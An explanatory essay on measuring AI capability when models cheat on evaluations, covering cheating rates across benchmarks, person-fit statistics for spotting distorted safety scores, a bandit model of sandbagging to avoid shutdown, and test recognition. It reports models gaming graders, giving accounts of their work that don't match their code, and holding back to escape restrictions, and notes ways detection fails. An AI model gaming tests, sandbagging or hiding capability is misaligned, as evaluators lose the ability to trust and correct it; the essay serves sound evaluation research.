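The highest of the three figures for Sol is about 24 times the lowest. That is about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months, the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original chart. Errors in the human completion times matter much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.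 Such an error also tends to shift all models together, whereas cheating shifts some far more than others and so can change their order. By METR's usual rule, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. By the most generous rule, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6, unless the same rule raised Opus's figure nearly as much.

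METR fell back on other evidence. From benchmark results that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. That seems reasonable, but it means that the time horizon contributed little to the verdict. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

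METR has since expanded its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks let the suite measure stronger models, but the evaluator still has to decide how to score an attempt that involves cheating.

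### How much does cheating vary?

Models cheat at different rates, so the choice of rule can change their ranking as well as their scores. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the chance of cheating is 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. The testing company Gray Swan found a similar range over 25 scenarios, with rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

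Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 4%, 11% or about 30%, depending on whether Gray Swan, the Center for AI Safety or peralice designed the opportunity to cheat, so an evaluator can't use the rate from one benchmark to correct scores on another. METR thinks the wording of tasks and prompts also influences how much cheating it sees, and Mantas Mazeika, an author of CheatBench, told IT Brew that telling a model to do its own work sometimes helps.

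A low rate of observed misbehaviour is also ambiguous. Peralice at first took Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grading errors because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest, but then found that the account didn't match the code. METR found Sol's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would notice anything worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

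### A statistic for unlikely records

Evaluators would like to detect distorted scores from the answers alone. Person-fit statistics, which come from educational testing, look for records that are improbable given the agent's own estimated ability, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones. The usual one, $l_z$, dates from a 1985 paper by Drasgow, Levine and Williams. The calculation has three steps:

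1. Estimate the agent's ability from all its answers. Item response theory then gives the probability $P_i$ that an agent of that ability passes item $i$.
2. Calculate how probable the actual record is. With $x_i = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a fail, the logarithm of its probability is $l = \sum_i [x_i \ln P_i + (1-x_i)\ln(1-P_i)]$.
3. Compare $l$ with the values that an agent of that ability would typically produce, by subtracting their mean $E$ and dividing by their standard deviation:

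$$l_z = \frac{l - E}{\sqrt{V}},$$

$$E = \sum_i \big[P_i \ln P_i + (1-P_i)\ln(1-P_i)\big], \qquad V = \sum_i P_i(1-P_i)\left(\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}\right)^2.$$

If an agent should pass four items with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%, the log-likelihood of its record has an expected value $E$ of −1.65 and a standard deviation of 1.22. Under the Rasch model, every record with two passes on these items gives the same estimate of ability.

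| Items passed | $l$ | $l_z$ |
|---|---|---|
| The two easiest | −0.66 | 0.82 |
| The second and third easiest | −4.24 | −2.13 |
| The two hardest | −7.82 | −5.07 |

A total score can't distinguish these three agents, but $l_z$ picks out the last two as odd.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried this on language models. They collected the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks and estimated the properties of each item. They then told some models, in instructions given before the conversation, that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The "ability" measured here is mostly a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the instructions raised scores, making the models look safer than they normally are. The statistic responds to odd answer patterns whether scores rise or fall, but its detection rates may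 differ for a model that hides its skill at chemistry.

The researchers set the cutoff at −0.87, which wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models. Some of the altered models changed their behaviour only in their weakest category of harm, some only when a trigger phrase appeared, and some on every item.

| When the model changed its behaviour | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| In one category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
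| After a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The last figure depends heavily on the instructions. The statistic flagged 7 of 10 runs when the instructions gave the agent an incentive to be cautious, but 4 of 21 (19%) with the two other wordings, which is hard to distinguish from the 10% false-alarm rate. The Rasch model predicts this weakness for an agent that shifts every item by the same amount.

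A flag is also weaker evidence than you would expect from the detection rates. If 5 models in 100 distort their answers in one category, the test will correctly flag 4 or 5 of them and wrongly flag 9 or 10 of the other 95, so about two thirds of the flagged models will be false positives.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for uniform changes by comparing each model's estimated ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate. This flagged 84% of the runs that person-fit handles badly. Using both checks together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind, but raised more false alarms than either check alone. The comparison also needs an earlier estimate from when the model wasn't holding back. A new model has no earlier estimate, and a model that has held back since its first test will show no change. The researchers add that models following an instruction may be easier to catch than models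 trained to deceive.

### Equal ability, different answers

In the same data, models with equal scores still differed on many individual items. The 134 models with complete records form 8,911 pairs, and a 40-item test could tell apart the models in all but 41 of these pairs on at least one of the eight benchmarks. Those 41 pairs match in estimated ability on all eight, yet the two models in a pair received different scores on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

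Some of the 1,052 disagreements are noise. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked the same model the same questions again, the scored answers changed on about 3% of items in one benchmark and 25% in another, where the scoring is unstable. If the remaining benchmarks were like the first, repetition alone would account for roughly 320 of the disagreements.

The rest doesn't refute a single scale for each benchmark. Under item response theory, two equally able agents will often disagree, meaning that one passes an item the other fails. If both have an 88% chance of passing half the items and a 12% chance of passing the other half, they will disagree on 21% of all items on average. But the theory attributes those disagreements to chance, while the repeated runs suggest that many are lasting differences between models. A buyer who cares about particular questions can't treat two models as interchangeable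 just because their scores match.

The eight benchmarks don't form a single scale. One factor explained 47% of the variance in models' abilities and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they scored better on benchmarks of the first kind and worse on the second. If a model becomes more cautious whenever it suspects it is being tested, its score will rise on one kind and fall on the other, and averaging the two will hide both changes.

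### Telling a sandbagger from a weak agent

Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, approach detection by modelling the agent's motives. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs. In their version, an agent takes a 50-round test that measures dangerous capabilities. Each round it chooses one of five actions and receives a danger score between 0 and 90, which is also its reward. If the total reaches a limit, the evaluator shuts the agent down and it loses everything. Otherwise, the agent acts freely for a further $T'$ rounds.

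The agent's most dangerous action earns 78.4 points a round on average, so the value of its best strategy is

$$W + 78.4\,P\,T',$$

where $W$ is the reward it expects from the test itself and $P$ is its chance of staying below the limit. With a limit of 200 and 100 rounds of freedom, release is worth 7,840 points and the test can yield at most 200. One extra percentage point of $P$ is worth 78 points, about as much as a whole round of the agent's favourite action. A rational agent will therefore hold back, even though it gains nothing from the low score as such.

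To detect sandbagging, Dyer and colleagues divide the probability of the observed scores under the optimal sandbagger by their probability under an honest agent that can manage only the weakest action. Suppose the limit is lenient enough for a sandbagger to start with its favourite action, which has a 75% chance of scoring 90, while the weakest action has a 1% chance. A first score of 90 multiplies the odds of sandbagging over incompetence by 75, and a second multiplies them by 75 again. If the sandbagger also chooses the weakest action, every score is equally probable for both agents, so the ratio doesn't change.

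This is why the test works best when the limit is generous. In simulations with a limit of 500, it separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly, even when the agent stood to gain $10^{200}$ rounds of freedom. With a limit of 100 and only 100 rounds of freedom, it was almost useless, because a strict limit leaves a sandbagger no room to show what it can do. But a limit of 500 also passes an agent that gives five of the most dangerous responses, which total 450, so an evaluator can't simply relax the limit to make detection easier. Dyer and colleagues suggest influencing what the agent believes about the limit and its later freedom, which becomes harder as agents get better at modelling their evaluators.

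The test has been tried only in simulations, and it assumes that the evaluator knows exactly how a sandbagger and an honest weak agent would each behave. Its inventors accept that an advanced agent might foresee the test and hold back in some other way. No test that uses only scores can detect an agent that fully reproduces a weaker agent's behaviour. An evaluator with access to the model itself has other options. Dyer and colleagues cite 2024 work by Tice and colleagues, who found that making small random changes to the weights of models that were holding back could improve their performance. Such an improvement raises the lower bound on a model's capability, but a lack of improvement doesn't establish an upper bound.

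### Changing the incentives

If holding back is a rational choice, evaluators can try to make honest effort the better one. Suppose a high score costs the agent $L$ in restrictions and earns it a reward of $R$. The evaluator penalises flagged agents by $F$, and flags a share $p$ of those that hold back and a share $q$ of honest ones. An honest agent then expects $R - L - qF$ and one that holds back expects $-pF$, so honesty is at least as good when

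$$(p - q)F \ge L - R.$$

Suppose $L$ is 10, $R$ is 2 and $q$ is 10%. If detection works as well as person-fit did for changes in one category (90%), a penalty of 10 is enough. At 35%, its rate for changes on every item, the penalty has to be 32, and at 19% it has to be about 89. One honest agent in ten would also receive a penalty of that size.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows what the agent values, and that the agent will respond to the penalty by trying harder. It might instead learn to avoid whatever triggers the flag. METR credits OpenAI for not training Sol on its visible reasoning, because this reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. Rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. SepaRank, for example, rewarded proposers more for false commitments than for true ones.

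The most direct remedy is to lower $L$, so that the agent loses nothing by scoring high. A developer can do this when a test only guides research, but a regulator can't when the purpose of the test is to restrict every system above some level of capability.

Private and randomised questions stop an agent from preparing for the specific questions it will face, but it can still tell that it is being tested. Infobae reports that OpenAI says each generation of its models recognises tests more easily, from clues such as synthetic data or inconsistent responses from simulated tools, and that even replays of real conversations can be recognisable as tests. Scoring agents on real use avoids this, but different users bring different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

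An evaluator who can't hide the test can still estimate how much recognising it affects the score, by giving the same tasks with and without an announcement, as peralice did. The difference between the two results is probably an underestimate, because some agents will recognise the unannounced version too. Publishing it next to the score would give readers something to use for $d$ and $e$, which is close to what cheema asks of Anthropic.

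### Is recognising a test a capability?

It takes skill to notice that a tool's output is inconsistent, work out what an examiner wants, or find a bug in a grading program. A security company might pay for these abilities. The discussion so far has treated recognizing a test as an obstacle to measuring the agent's real capability, but if capability is what an agent can do when it tries, it seems arbitrary to leave these abilities out.

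On that view, Sol's 270-hour figure measures how long a task the agent can get past a grader by any means, so it isn't simply a mistake. The figure may be useful to someone assessing the risk of an agent that ignores rules, but not to an employer who needs working software, because a trick that satisfies one test suite is worthless elsewhere. In the notation of the general definition, the risk assessor and the employer have different collections $G$ in mind, and an agent may rank higher on one than on the other.

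An agent's skill at recognising tests is distinct from its habit of using that skill. The skill seems to grow with general capability, if OpenAI is right that its more powerful models recognise tests more easily. The habit varies between developers, from 1% to 63% in Gray Swan's scenarios, and this variation looks more like a result of training than of ability. Telling Fable 5.2 about the benchmark changed its behaviour much more than it changed Fable 5.1's, which may reflect a greater skill at using such information. Fable 5.2's choice to stop cheating reflects a habit.

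A cheating rate therefore doesn't belong on a scale of capability, and neither does a score that mixes cheating with honest work. Skill at finding flaws can go on the scale if the evaluator tests it openly, for example by giving agents a flawed exam and asking them to report every flaw. Suppose one agent reports eight of ten flaws when asked but exploits none in an ordinary exam, while another can find only five and exploits them all. The first agent is better at finding flaws, although exploiting them would raise only the second agent's score.
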